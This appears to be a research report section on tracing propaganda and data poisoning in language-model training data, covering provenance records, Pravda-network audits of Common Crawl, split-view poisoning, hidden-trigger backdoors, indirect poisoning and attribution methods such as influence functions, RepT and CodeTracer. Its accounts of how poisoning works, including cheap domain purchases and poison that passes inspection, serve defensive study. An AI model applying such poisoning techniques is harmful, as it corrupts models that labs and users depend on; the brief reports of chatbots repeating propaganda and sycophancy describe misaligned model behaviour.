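Shared infrastructure is evidence that the same people administer a group of sites, but those sites may not share a purpose. The web-design company behind the network also built sites for caterers, clinics and transport firms, and a careless search for the company's marks could have picked up those sites too.

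### The records a lab could keep

One useful record is a content hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's exact contents that changes if the file changes. The table lists this and the other main records, with some innocent explanations for what a lab might find in them.

| Record | What it can reveal | Innocent explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web address | Pages from sites on a known list | Unrelated sites with similar names |
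| Fetch time | A date by which the page existed; bursts of new pages | The crawler's own schedule |
| Content hash | Exact copies; pages that changed between fetches | Syndication, routine edits, changing adverts |
| Domain registration and security certificate | Sites that someone set up together | A publisher with many titles; a cheap host that shares certificates among customers |
| Server address, analytics and advertising codes | Sites that use one machine or account | Shared hosting, web designers, advertising intermediaries |
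| Links between sites | Sites that promote one another | Ordinary citation, including links in articles that refute a claim |
| Edit history | Who added a passage, when, and whether anyone removed it | Ordinary disputes between editors |
| Filter decisions | Discarded copies of a document that survived | Repeated crawls of one page |

The lab's own crawler and filters can produce some of these records. Others, such as registration data, have to come from outside, and the lab can match them to its corpus by domain. Matching by domain should take far less computation than comparing documents, because there are far fewer domains than documents.

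The best time to collect outside records is during the crawl, because websites disappear. Hounsel, Holland and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Disinformation Websites Using Infrastructure Features*, began with 758 known disinformation sites, of which 575 had already gone offline or changed use. The researchers used archives to reconstruct the records of 368 of those, but could not do so for the other 207, more than a quarter of the original list.

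Analytics and advertising codes are among the more specific links between sites. Many website owners insert a code from Google that counts visitors or collects advertising revenue, and someone who runs several sites may use one account for all of them. In *Leveraging Google's Publisher-specific IDs to Detect Website Administration*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2022) looked for these codes on 962,000 popular websites. They connected sites that shared codes, kept only the strongest 5% of the connections, and found 2,369 groups, mostly pairs, covering about 11,000 sites.

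Before this, the researchers had to set aside some groups of thousands of websites that shared only an intermediary that handled their advertising or traffic. A lab would need to do the same. It would also need to keep the original page code, which is normally discarded when the article's text is extracted, because the researchers found over 99% of the advertising codes there.

Hounsel and colleagues tried to recognise disinformation sites from 33 features of their domains, certificates and hosting, without reading any articles. Their classifier achieved an AUC of 0.95 for disinformation on a test collection with roughly equal numbers of disinformation, news and other sites. They then ran it for five days on 1.3 million websites. When they checked 100 of the sites it had labelled as disinformation, only five actually were.

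One reason for the drop is that disinformation sites are rare, so even with a low error rate, most of the sites flagged are false alarms. Another possible reason is that the classifier may have partly learned to recognise dead websites, since about two-thirds of the disinformation sites in the training data were defunct and all the news sites were live. The researchers still considered the classifier useful for human reviewers, who could discard the false alarms quickly, and the pilot found two disinformation sites that nobody had reported.

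VIGINUM's task was easier because it already had one suspicious site and was looking for others that matched it in several specific ways. Records of origin seem much more useful for finding the rest of a network than for finding its first member.

Records of origin also take time or money to disguise, as Hounsel and colleagues point out. To use an old domain, for example, an operator must either plan years ahead or buy one. That would discourage a small marketer more than a government, though even well-funded operations reuse infrastructure. Qurium (2024), a digital-security organisation, describes how Doppelgänger, a Russian operation known for imitating news sites, relies on a constant supply of new hosting providers, but these connect to the rest of the internet through the same few networks. Finding no shared records is only weak evidence that sites are independent, since a patient operator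 can pay to keep their records separate.

Even a web address can misidentify a document's source. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains supposedly associated with the Pravda network and found 1.97 million matches from 2024. But the search also found 880,000 matches from 2020, three years before the network's Pravda-branded sites appeared, and a third of the non-English matches were in Slovak. Pravda is also the name of a long-established Slovak newspaper, and Ukrainska Pravda is a leading Ukrainian news site, so the search probably caught a lot of genuine journalism. Brandizzi classed only 2.68% of the matches as hardcore propaganda.

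The same error could explain a result that Brandizzi attributes to poor filtering. In Nemotron, a filtered corpus from the chip company Nvidia, the matches made up 30 per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. If many of the matches came from professional newspapers, the filter correctly rated those articles as high quality.

A list of individual articles is safer than a list of domains. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026), by CheckFirst, a Finnish company that monitors the network, describes one such list. The list contains 15 million articles from 88 sites, published between June 2023 and October 2026. CheckFirst counted 6.8 million for 2025, nearly twice the usual estimate of 3.6 million a year. A lab with access to the full list could search for these exact articles in its corpus and among the documents its filters had removed.

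### Pages that change after someone checks them

The owner of a web address can change what is there at any time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how this could corrupt large collections of captioned images. The compilers distributed only addresses and captions, so each lab had to download the images itself, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domains had expired, and a new owner could put different images at the old addresses. The lab's model would then train on different images from the ones the compilers saw, which is why the researchers call this split-view poisoning.

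"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either of two popular collections. In a local test on one of these, which has about 400 million images, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

The researchers also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found no malicious ones. The closest match in one collection belonged to a domain squatter who answered every image request with an advert.

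The lab can detect the substitution by comparing hashes. The compiler stores a hash of each image when adding it to the list, and the lab calculates another after downloading the image. If the two differ, the file has changed and the lab can discard it. This catches any change made after the first hash, but not a file that was already poisoned by then.

A mismatch is also poor evidence of an attack. Carlini and colleagues had the original files for a collection of 3.3 million images from 2018. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or re-encoding an image changes its hash, so a lab that insisted on exact matches would lose most of the collection. More tolerant hashes still match after small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool them.

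The maintainers of six dataset collections adopted the defence by publishing hashes after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional check to the program used for about three-quarters of the downloads they observed. However, three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Text corpora built from Common Crawl are less exposed to this problem, because the archive distributes the pages themselves and every lab that uses a snapshot gets the same copies. But Common Crawl has no trusted original to check a page against. An investigator can use a hash to check whether the page online today is the one the crawler fetched, but needs the old copy to see what changed. For one image collection, Carlini and colleagues had only the embeddings of the original images, so they could measure how similar the old and new images were but could not compare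 the files.

The lab should save the original file as well as the extracted text. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) examines PDFs whose extracted text differs from the text on the screen, and finds that many extraction tools are vulnerable. A reviewer who opened such a PDF might see nothing wrong.

Wikipedia keeps much better records than most of the web because it logs the time and account of every edit. VIGINUM could therefore establish that a user had added two Pravda links to a French article about the Red Sea the day after it was created. The log also shows bad edits that a snapshot captured before editors removed them. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia hold each snapshot back and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught on the English edition from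 50% to 90%.

### The DFRLab audit of Common Crawl

In an April 2026 audit, DFRLab researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for known propaganda. They then gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening of an article and checked whether it would continue with the article's own words. A long, exact continuation is very unlikely to happen by chance, so it is good evidence that the model trained on a copy of the text.

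| Material | What Common Crawl had | What the model reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English-language Pravda articles | 37 in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | No useful test, because most articles were newer than the model |
| RT article about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 captures in 2023 | The article, almost word for word |
| RRN, a Doppelgänger site | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Nothing found |
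| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells without article text | Nothing found |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | One release almost word for word, and a company's contact details |

The Pravda figures show that a large amount of the network's material reached Common Crawl's archive, but the thousandfold increase may be partly due to how the pages were counted. The English site had its own domain in 2023 and later moved to one shared by the whole network, and DFRLab seems to have counted pages only at the later address. The archive also held only a small part of the site. CheckFirst counted 2.4 million articles on the English site by October 2026, which suggests that Common Crawl had something like 2% or 3% of its output in late 2025.

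DFRLab concludes that this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects of interest to Moscow. The audit doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody measured those responses or tracked whether the pages passed a lab's filters. About one in eighty documents remained after the whole Olmo 3 pipeline. At that rate, roughly 500 of the 40,000 pages would remain, although the rate for news articles may be higher or lower than average.

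The RT result is the strongest evidence in the audit that state propaganda got into a model, but it is less informative about the route. Meta removes duplicates, so the model may have seen fewer than 17 copies from RT's own page. Other websites often repost RT's articles, so it may also have seen many more copies from elsewhere. The route is also unclear for the press release that Llama completed, which promoted an Iraq War documentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. A commercial newswire distributed the release, so the model could have learned it from any site that published it.

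Llama's failure to reproduce RRN articles is harder to interpret. The test can't show that Llama did not train on the archived pages, although DFRLab takes the result as evidence that it didn't. Models mostly memorise text that they encounter repeatedly, and they can learn from an article without being able to recite it. DFRLab also doesn't report how many articles it tried from each source, so its choice of examples may have affected the contrast between RT and RRN.

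A model's developer could answer most of these questions by searching its own training data. If it had logged its filters' decisions, it would also know whether the RRN pages were missing because the crawler never fetched them, a quality filter rejected them, or they were removed as duplicates.

### Proving what went into a model

Several methods are meant to make claims about training data checkable, but they check different things. One audits whole datasets. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Data Provenance Initiative found licensing and attribution problems across widely used corpora, including ambiguous and missing metadata. A lab can use such an audit to learn who compiled a dataset, on what terms, and where its documentation has gaps. The audit isn't designed to find planted pages, and a properly licensed corpus can still contain a lot of propaganda.

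Documentation written by a dataset's compilers has a similar limit, because it records only what they say they collected and how they say they filtered it. If they also publish hashes of the data and code, a lab can at least check that it has the files the documentation describes. When records are missing, a language model can help guess where a dataset came from, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* warns of hallucination and confirmation bias, so the guess is better used as a lead than as evidence.

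*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) gave AI agents a set of checks to run on scientific datasets that might have been poisoned. Agreement with other datasets was by far the strongest predictor of whether the agents judged a dataset high-risk, followed by statistical anomalies. Verifying the associated paper and assessing its social credibility, which are closer to questions of origin, were much weaker predictors. This ranking shows which checks the agents relied on, not necessarily which ones best reveal poisoning.

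Signed content credentials apply to single files. A publisher signs an article with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone can then check that the holder of that key signed it and that the text hasn't changed since. This would help a lab distinguish a newspaper's article from a forgery that used its name. It wouldn't show that the article was true, and the operators of a propaganda site could sign their own work. Little web text now has such credentials, and a pipeline that extracts plain text can easily strip out the signature.

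Proofs of training data concern the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes that a developer give an auditor a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and intermediate checkpoints. The auditor tests whether the transcript is authentic. This requires the developer to trust the auditor with all of that material.

More recent methods are designed to reveal less. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an authorised dataset using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims to prove that particular data was not used, which would help a lab convince customers that it had removed a suspected campaign. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) certifies how a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses, but not how the model was trained. For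 a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations it covered took 131 seconds to prove.

These proofs would not show whether someone had planted material in the data. A developer who had unknowingly trained on a planted article could still produce a valid proof, as long as the article was in the declared dataset. The proofs are most useful to people outside the lab, or to a lab that builds on someone else's model. A lab investigating its own corpus already has the data and will learn more from ordinary logs.

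### Where the records disappear

A large lab could afford to log the duplicates it removes, as RefinedGAW's compilers did. Olmo 3's pipeline removed 26 billion exact copies. If each log entry recorded the address, fetch time and hash in about 200 bytes, the full log would take up about five terabytes, which is little storage for a lab of that size.

Rewritten pages are harder to trace. Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to produce more or cleaner training text. The new version doesn't match the original's hash or contain any of its page code, but it may well repeat the original's claim. Unless the lab stores the source page's identifier with every rewritten version, nobody can trace the claim back to the site that published it.

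Licensed data can also lack a useful record of its origin. A supplier may deliver millions of articles as plain text, with no web addresses or fetch times, and may have bought some of them from others. A lab can ask for the original records as a condition of the purchase, but it is unlikely to recover them later if the supplier didn't keep them.

For synthetic data, the relevant origin is the model that generated the text, together with its instructions and any source documents. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden behaviours in models, argues that protecting synthetic datasets should be a high priority and calls data auditing "significantly underdeveloped". It cites a technique called Phantom Transfer, which produces poisoned datasets that pass inspection even when the defenders know exactly what the attack is meant to do. This is a good argument for records of origin, because if reading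 the text can't reveal the problem, knowing which model wrote it may be the only lead.

### Planted text on reputable sites

Checking a site's registration and hosting won't help if the site is genuine and someone else planted text on it. The comments that Graf and colleagues simulated, for example, would have appeared on ordinary pages with ordinary histories. A lab that trusted everything from a respected domain would also be trusting the site's commenters, its advertisers and anyone whose press releases it published.

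Respectable sites also cite bad ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 websites outside the Pravda network that had linked to its articles within a year. The researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible. They included pages from The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes the same problem on Wikipedia, where CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to the network across 44 language editions.

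The link graph is a poor guide to a site's trustworthiness. Common Crawl favours well-connected sites, so a link from a major newspaper may help a propaganda site get crawled even if the newspaper's article debunks it.

This objection is a serious problem for a lab that rates whole domains. A more careful lab would record whether each passage came from the body of an article, a comment, an advertisement or a news agency. The original page code often makes this possible. The lab could also stop relying on a domain's reputation after the domain changes owner, which registration records may reveal.

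Even then, the lab would know only what kind of passage it had. Wikipedia publishes the account behind each edit, but most websites don't publish commenters' email addresses, IP addresses and login times. If forty commenters on a newspaper's site make the same false claim, the newspaper is in a much better position than the lab to find out whether they are one person.

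## The view that the trained model can point back to the documents

If those forty comments changed a model's output, they did so by changing its weights, which the lab has. In training-data attribution, an investigator starts with a symptom, such as repeated claims in the model's output that a particular relief group steals aid, and looks for the training documents that caused it.

One reason to start with the trained model is that an investigator who has noticed a symptom already knows which subject to examine. Someone who compares texts has to guess which subjects a campaign might target, and someone who traces domains needs a first suspicious site. A quick search can reduce billions of documents to a few thousand plausible ones, so the slower methods have to score only those. The planted documents don't need to share a style, date or publisher, because the investigator looks for their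 shared effect on the model. Attribution can also help determine whether the planted material had any effect, which can't be established from the text or its records.

### What it means for a document to cause an answer

Researchers in this field say a document caused an answer if a model trained on everything except that document would have answered differently. DFRLab's text-completion tests measured memorisation, which is different because a model can recite an article that has no bearing on the answer. The direct test of causation is to remove the document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but doing this for every document in a corpus is too expensive.

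Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the standard formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*I*(*d*, *q*) = −∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*d*)

- *d* is a training document and *q* is the answer under investigation.
- *L* is the loss, which is low for text that the model finds probable.
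- ∇*L*(*d*) is the gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number is the rate at which the loss on the document would change if that weight increased. ∇*L*(*q*) is the same for the answer, and the ᵀ turns the list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table that records how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where it curves sharply, the rest of the training data holds the weights in place, and multiplying by the inverse, *H*⁻¹, reduces the document's estimated effect.
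- *I* is the rate at which the loss on the answer would change if training gave the document slightly more weight. A negative value means that the document makes the answer more likely.

Removing one of *n* documents changes the loss on the answer by about −*I*/*n*.

Suppose a model consists of a single number, its rating of a company out of ten. Four honest reviews give the company 2, and one planted review gives it 7. The loss on each review is half the squared difference between the model's rating and the review's, so training brings the rating to the average, 3. The lab wants to know what is pushing the model towards a rating of 7.

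The gradient is 3 − 7 = −4 for both a rating of 7 and the planted review. *H* is 1 here, so the planted review's influence is −(−4 × −4) = −16. An honest review has a gradient of 3 − 2 = 1 and an influence of −(−4 × 1) = +4. The signs are right, because the planted review makes a 7 more likely and the honest ones make it less likely. The formula predicts that removing the planted review would raise the loss on a 7 by 16/5, or 3.2. Retraining without it would actually lower the rating to 2 and raise the loss from 8 to 12.5, an increase of 4.5. The estimate is too low because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change.

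For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, far too many to store. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which does not happen with large networks. Researchers therefore use approximations, and the methods differ mainly in what they approximate.

### How the methods differ

One family of methods keeps the influence formula and simplifies the Hessian. EK-FAC, for example, treats each layer of the model separately and replaces that layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables. TrackStar, the method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also compresses the gradients. This let the researchers score all 365 million passages in a pretraining set of 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) for a model with 8 billion weights. This is among the largest searches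 of its kind, but Olmo 3's final mix has almost nine times as many documents. The computation needed grows in proportion to both model size and data size.

Other methods leave out the Hessian and measure how similar the document's gradient is to the answer's. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the procedure by training the model slightly towards the suspicious answer and slightly away from it, then checking which training documents became easier or harder for it to predict. Still other methods compare the model's internal states when it reads the document and when it produces the answer, without using the weights.

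*TRAK* (2023) uses a simpler surrogate for the real model. It compresses the gradients and treats the network as linear, which makes the influence calculation manageable. The researchers tested it on a language model they had trained further on short abstracts. They took questions that the model could answer only after this training and looked for the abstracts it had learned the answers from.

Exact-text tracing finds training text that matches a model's output, but doesn't estimate whether that text caused the output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of training tokens for long word sequences that also appear in the output, using an index to keep each search fast. Rewording defeats this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code left OLMoTrace with short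 fragments that many files share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

Exact matching also works poorly for opinions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran the same kind of search on a model's moral judgements. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in the judgement. A lab that used this search to trace a slanted answer might find the source of the model's phrases but not of the slant.

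| Method | How it ranks documents | Scale or cost | Main weakness here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions with a simplified Hessian | Estimated effect of giving the document more weight | 365 million passages, 8-billion-weight model | Cost; loses evidence confined to a few words |
| Gradient similarity | Whether the document and the answer push the weights the same way | 140 hours for about 5,000 examples in one test on a 7-billion-weight model | Sensitive to length and gradient size |
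| Similarity of internal states | Whether the model processes the two texts alike | 70-billion-weight model, but only about 5,000 examples | May find look-alikes instead of causes |
| TRAK | Influence in a simpler stand-in model | A small number of saved models is enough | Fails when many documents state the same fact |
| Exact-text tracing | Shared word sequences | Trillions of tokens | Misses rewording |
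| Retraining without a group | Measured change in behaviour | Thousands of GPU-hours even for small models | Tests one group at a time |

The methods often produce different lists of suspect documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that used the same kind of information, such as gradients, agreed moderately well, while those that used different kinds agreed little, and their agreement varied by task. A document that ranks highly under several kinds of method is therefore a better lead than one that ranks first under a single method, although nobody has shown that agreement guarantees that the document caused the model's behavior.

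### Tests with known poison

The most impressive results come from *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which planted bad examples in small training sets and tried to find them again. Its method, RepT, gives each example a signature that combines the model's internal state just after it reads the prompt with a gradient showing how that kind of state would have to change for the model to begin the response. RepT then ranks the training examples by how closely their signatures match the bad answer's.

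The researchers used three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. If they planted N examples, the table shows how many of the N top-ranked examples were planted ones. Each range covers the three models. LESS, a gradient-similarity method, did better than most of the others at finding harmful answers.

| Planted material | Chance | Influence functions | LESS | RepT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 harmful answers among 5,000 | 5% | 10–23% | 24–29% | 97–99% |
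| 250 answers with a hidden trigger among 5,000 | 5% | 4–6% | 5–8% | almost 100% |
| 100 false statements about silver among 1,000 | 10% | 35–43% | 18–23% | 94–98% |
| 100 false statements about Canada among 1,000 | 10% | 28–39% | 22–26% | 88–92% |

RepT was also fast, taking 0.43 hours on a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model. At that rate, processing Olmo 3's 3.15 billion documents would take around 270,000 hours. A large lab could do this in under two weeks by splitting the work across a thousand machines.

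Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. Planted examples made up 5% or 10% of these training sets, a far higher share than any campaign could expect in a pretraining corpus. If one in 4,750 ordinary examples had outranked the planted ones, the test results would still have looked nearly perfect. In the Olmo 3 mix, the same error rate would rank about 660,000 ordinary documents above the planted ones. Pretraining documents also aren't divided into prompts and responses, so a lab would have to redesign the signature.

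The planted examples in each test also resembled one another, so RepT could have done well partly by recognising the resemblance. RepT's tests don't check for this, but *DataDignity* (2026) does. It trained models on invented encyclopaedia articles, then created look-alike articles on the same topics with the crucial facts removed. A good method should rank the real source above its look-alikes.

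A second line of research starts from a reported attack and traces it back to the training data responsible. Shan and colleagues introduced this forensic approach in *Poison Forensics* (2022), which uses clustering to isolate the data. In *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), Gao, Quan and colleagues compared that method with their own, CodeTracer, on code-completion models. They trained the models on 80,000 ordinary files and, for most attacks, 20 planted files that taught the models to write insecure code in certain contexts.

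When a user reports an insecure completion, CodeTracer works in three steps:

1. A language model describes what makes the code unsafe, ignoring superficial details such as variable names.
2. A search by embedding finds the 500 training files with the most similar passages.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and judges whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, while Poison Forensics missed 17% to 89%. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. CodeTracer still worked with 8 million ordinary files, and each investigation took under a minute and cost $0.33.

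In one test, CodeTracer caught about 20 planted files but also flagged 40 innocent ones. Those 40 are a tiny fraction of the 80,000 files, but they mean that only about a third of the flagged files were planted.

CodeTracer doesn't use the weights of the model under investigation. It starts from a symptom, searches for similar content, and assumes that files with the same unsafe behaviour caused the problem. This seems reasonable for a rare way of writing insecure code, but it would work less well for a slanted answer about a war, because thousands of sincere articles may express the same slant. The results for both RepT and CodeTracer also come only from fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training, so they don't establish that a lab could find a campaign in a pretraining corpus.

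### One fact in many wordings

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, study a case closer to a campaign written in many styles. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on made-up facts, which it could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact, from 1 to 50.

With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its 50 top-ranked documents were correct. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%, and no other gradient-based method ever exceeded 35%. When the researchers added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. These results are a serious problem for the view, because a disguised campaign repeats a claim in different words.

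A simple keyword search did well throughout, because each fact contained distinctive terms. A lab investigating claims about a little-known relief group could start by searching for the group's name. A name search would be less useful for claims about the United States or NATO, which appear in millions of documents.

Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. First, the evidence for a fact usually occupies a few words, but most methods average over the whole document. Second, the usual loss produces almost no gradient for a word the model already predicts confidently. If the model gives the right word a probability *p*, the gradient contains a factor of 1 − *p*, so at 99% confidence only a hundredth of the signal remains. Successful repetition tends to make a model confident, so a campaign that worked well might be harder to trace.

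The researchers addressed both causes by switching to a loss without the 1 − *p* factor and scoring each document by its ten most influential tokens instead of the average over all its tokens. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of correct documents recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. Scoring a few tokens at a time might also help find planted comments under long articles. But the gains from scoring the top tokens largely disappeared on another benchmark, and the best number of tokens varied between tasks. A lab with a real case would have no known correct documents to use in choosing that number.

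### Removing a suspect group

Even perfectly accurate scores for individual documents can understate a campaign's effect. In the company example, suppose there are 400 honest reviews and 100 planted ones, so the average is still 3. Removing any one planted review would lower the rating to about 2.99, while removing all 100 would lower it to 2. By the definition above, no single planted review is responsible for much, although together they account for the whole error. In a real model, random differences between training runs could easily hide an effect as small as 0.01.

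A lab can test the suspect documents as a group by training one copy of the model without them and another without a random set of the same size. If the behaviour weakens only in the first copy, the suspect documents helped to cause it. The random set should cover the same subject, because removing any large set of articles about a war could change a model's output about that war. Repeating each run a few times would show how much the results vary by chance.

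*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows that retraining a model without the suspected examples can give much clearer evidence than a ranking. Nautiyal rewarded a model for answering a nonsense word with another nonsense word, then retrained it without the rewarded examples. The frequency of the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random examples had no effect in any run.

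The attribution scores from closely matched experiments were much less convincing. They ranked planted examples near the top more than four times as often as chance would, but ranking by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, did as well or better in two of the three runs. Finer-grained results sometimes changed when Nautiyal generated new responses from the same model. A lab should compare any attribution score with a simple control like gradient size before relying on it.

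High scores don't reliably predict what removing an example will do, either. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that most affected whether a model declined to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models, deleting those examples or giving them extra weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples had strong effects. The scores therefore identified places where the model was open to influence, but didn't establish that the original text had caused the behaviour.

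Yu and colleagues got better results with facts. When they added both the new loss and top-token scoring to EK-FAC, removed the documents it ranked highest and retrained, accuracy fell by 46%, compared with 30% for standard EK-FAC. The two studies' results may differ because a fact comes from a limited number of documents, whereas a general tendency comes from small contributions across the data. Nautiyal cites related work that found sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, spread so widely that filtering it out would remove much of the other data too. If this explanation is right, attribution, like comparing texts, works better on a specific falsehood than on a general attitude.

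Retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) reports that checking attribution by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) needed 128 GPU-hours to train one model with 1.4 billion weights on 10 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with model size multiplied by the amount of text, so retraining the 8-billion-weight model used with TrackStar once would take something like 23,000 GPU-hours on the same hardware. A large lab could do that to investigate a serious case, but not to investigate every odd answer.

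The lab could use smaller models instead, which are cheaper to train but may not learn a claim in the same way. If it knows the crawl dates and training order, it might also restart from a checkpoint saved just before the suspect documents entered training. That works only if the documents are concentrated in one part of the training run, but labs generally shuffle their data.

If the behaviour persists after the lab removes the suspect documents, those documents could still have contributed to it. Other documents may have had the same effect, including planted ones that the lab failed to find and legitimate ones that quoted the claim.

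### Causes that nobody planted

A document can cause a false answer even if nobody intended it to. A newspaper might report an accusation against the relief group in order to refute it, and a model might learn the accusation better than the refutation. A blogger might repeat the accusation out of sincere belief. The article and the blog post would both correctly receive high influence scores. Attribution measures a document's effect on the model, and that effect is not evidence of why someone published the document or whether the publisher worked with others.

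The documents that led the model to make the claim may not mention it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that the most influential examples are not always passages that state the fact in question, although the two overlap more in larger models. This weakens the argument that a lab needs to search only a small part of its corpus, because a search for documents about the relief group will miss influential documents about other subjects.

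Planted documents can also have no measurable effect. If a model would have repeated a claim anyway because it is common on the web, removing the planted copies would not change its output. A lab that relied only on attribution would then miss the campaign.

Bouaziz and colleagues demonstrated indirect poisoning, in which the planted texts teach a model something that none of them contains. They trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights to give a secret response to a secret prompt, using planted text that made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The response never appeared in the corpus, so searching for it would have found nothing. An influence method might still find the planted texts, because it relies on their effect on the model rather than their content.

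This is a limited threat for now. Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners detect unauthorised use, and the secrets they used were random strings of tokens rather than persuasive claims. The planted texts were mostly gibberish, and an ordinary quality classifier rejected all of them. Still, the experiment shows that finding no document that contains what the model learned doesn't rule out poisoning.

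People may also try to manipulate the attribution itself. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, found that one participant in a jointly trained model could inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy. Web publishers have much less control over training than such participants, so the result may not apply to them. If a forensic system relies on user reports, someone could more simply invent a bad completion to make a lab investigate, and perhaps remove, another person's work. Gao, Quan and colleagues suggest that a human reviewer check reports before an investigation begins.

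### Finding and defining the symptom

Before using any of these methods, the lab has to choose how to measure the behaviour. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the same behaviour in several ways, using a simple image classifier for which they could calculate influence almost exactly. Some measures produced very different rankings of the training examples. The rankings also depended on how the researchers defined giving an example more weight and retraining the model. Two accurate methods can therefore disagree because they estimate different quantities.

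Suppose the lab measures the probability the model gives the sentence "The group steals aid from refugees." Any article about aid or refugees makes some of those words more probable, so harmless background articles may fill the top of the list. A better measure would be how much more probable "steals" is than "delivers" in the same sentence, because general knowledge about aid affects that comparison less. Nautiyal found that context matters too. A target built from the model's actual responses pointed in the right direction in all three runs, while one built by adding the planted word to the start of a reply gave almost no signal or the wrong one.

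The lab also has to check where the behaviour comes from. It should switch off web search to rule out retrieval, then test the model as it was before conversational training. If the behaviour is absent there, later training may be the cause. According to *DebugLM* (2026), attribution becomes unstable when a model goes through several training stages with different data and goals. DebugLM's remedy is to teach the model labels for its data sources during training, so that it can later connect an output to a source. The lab has to set this up before training begins, and the method can be only as reliable as the records behind the labels.

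The lab may never notice a symptom. A hidden behaviour that depends on a rare trigger won't appear in ordinary tests. A slight slant in answers about trade policy may not look wrong to anyone, particularly if earlier versions of the model had it too. The lab can look for symptoms by asking each checkpoint a fixed set of questions and investigating sudden changes, but it has to choose the questions, so attribution still depends partly on guessing what a campaign would target.

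## The sceptical view that most cases have ordinary explanations

Suspicion usually begins when a chatbot repeats propaganda. Sceptics accept that chatbots do this, but not that it shows anyone targeted their training data. The chatbot may have fetched a propaganda page while answering. The underlying model may have learned the claim from text written for human readers. Or the question may have fallen into a data void, where the chatbot could find only a few poor sources.

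Most of the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask chatbots about known falsehoods and score the answers. Four audits of Russian propaganda produced headline rates between 5% and 71%.

### Four audits side by side

The debate took off in March 2025, when *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported NewsGuard's finding that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claim in 48.2% of answers and were inconclusive in 18.2%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*.

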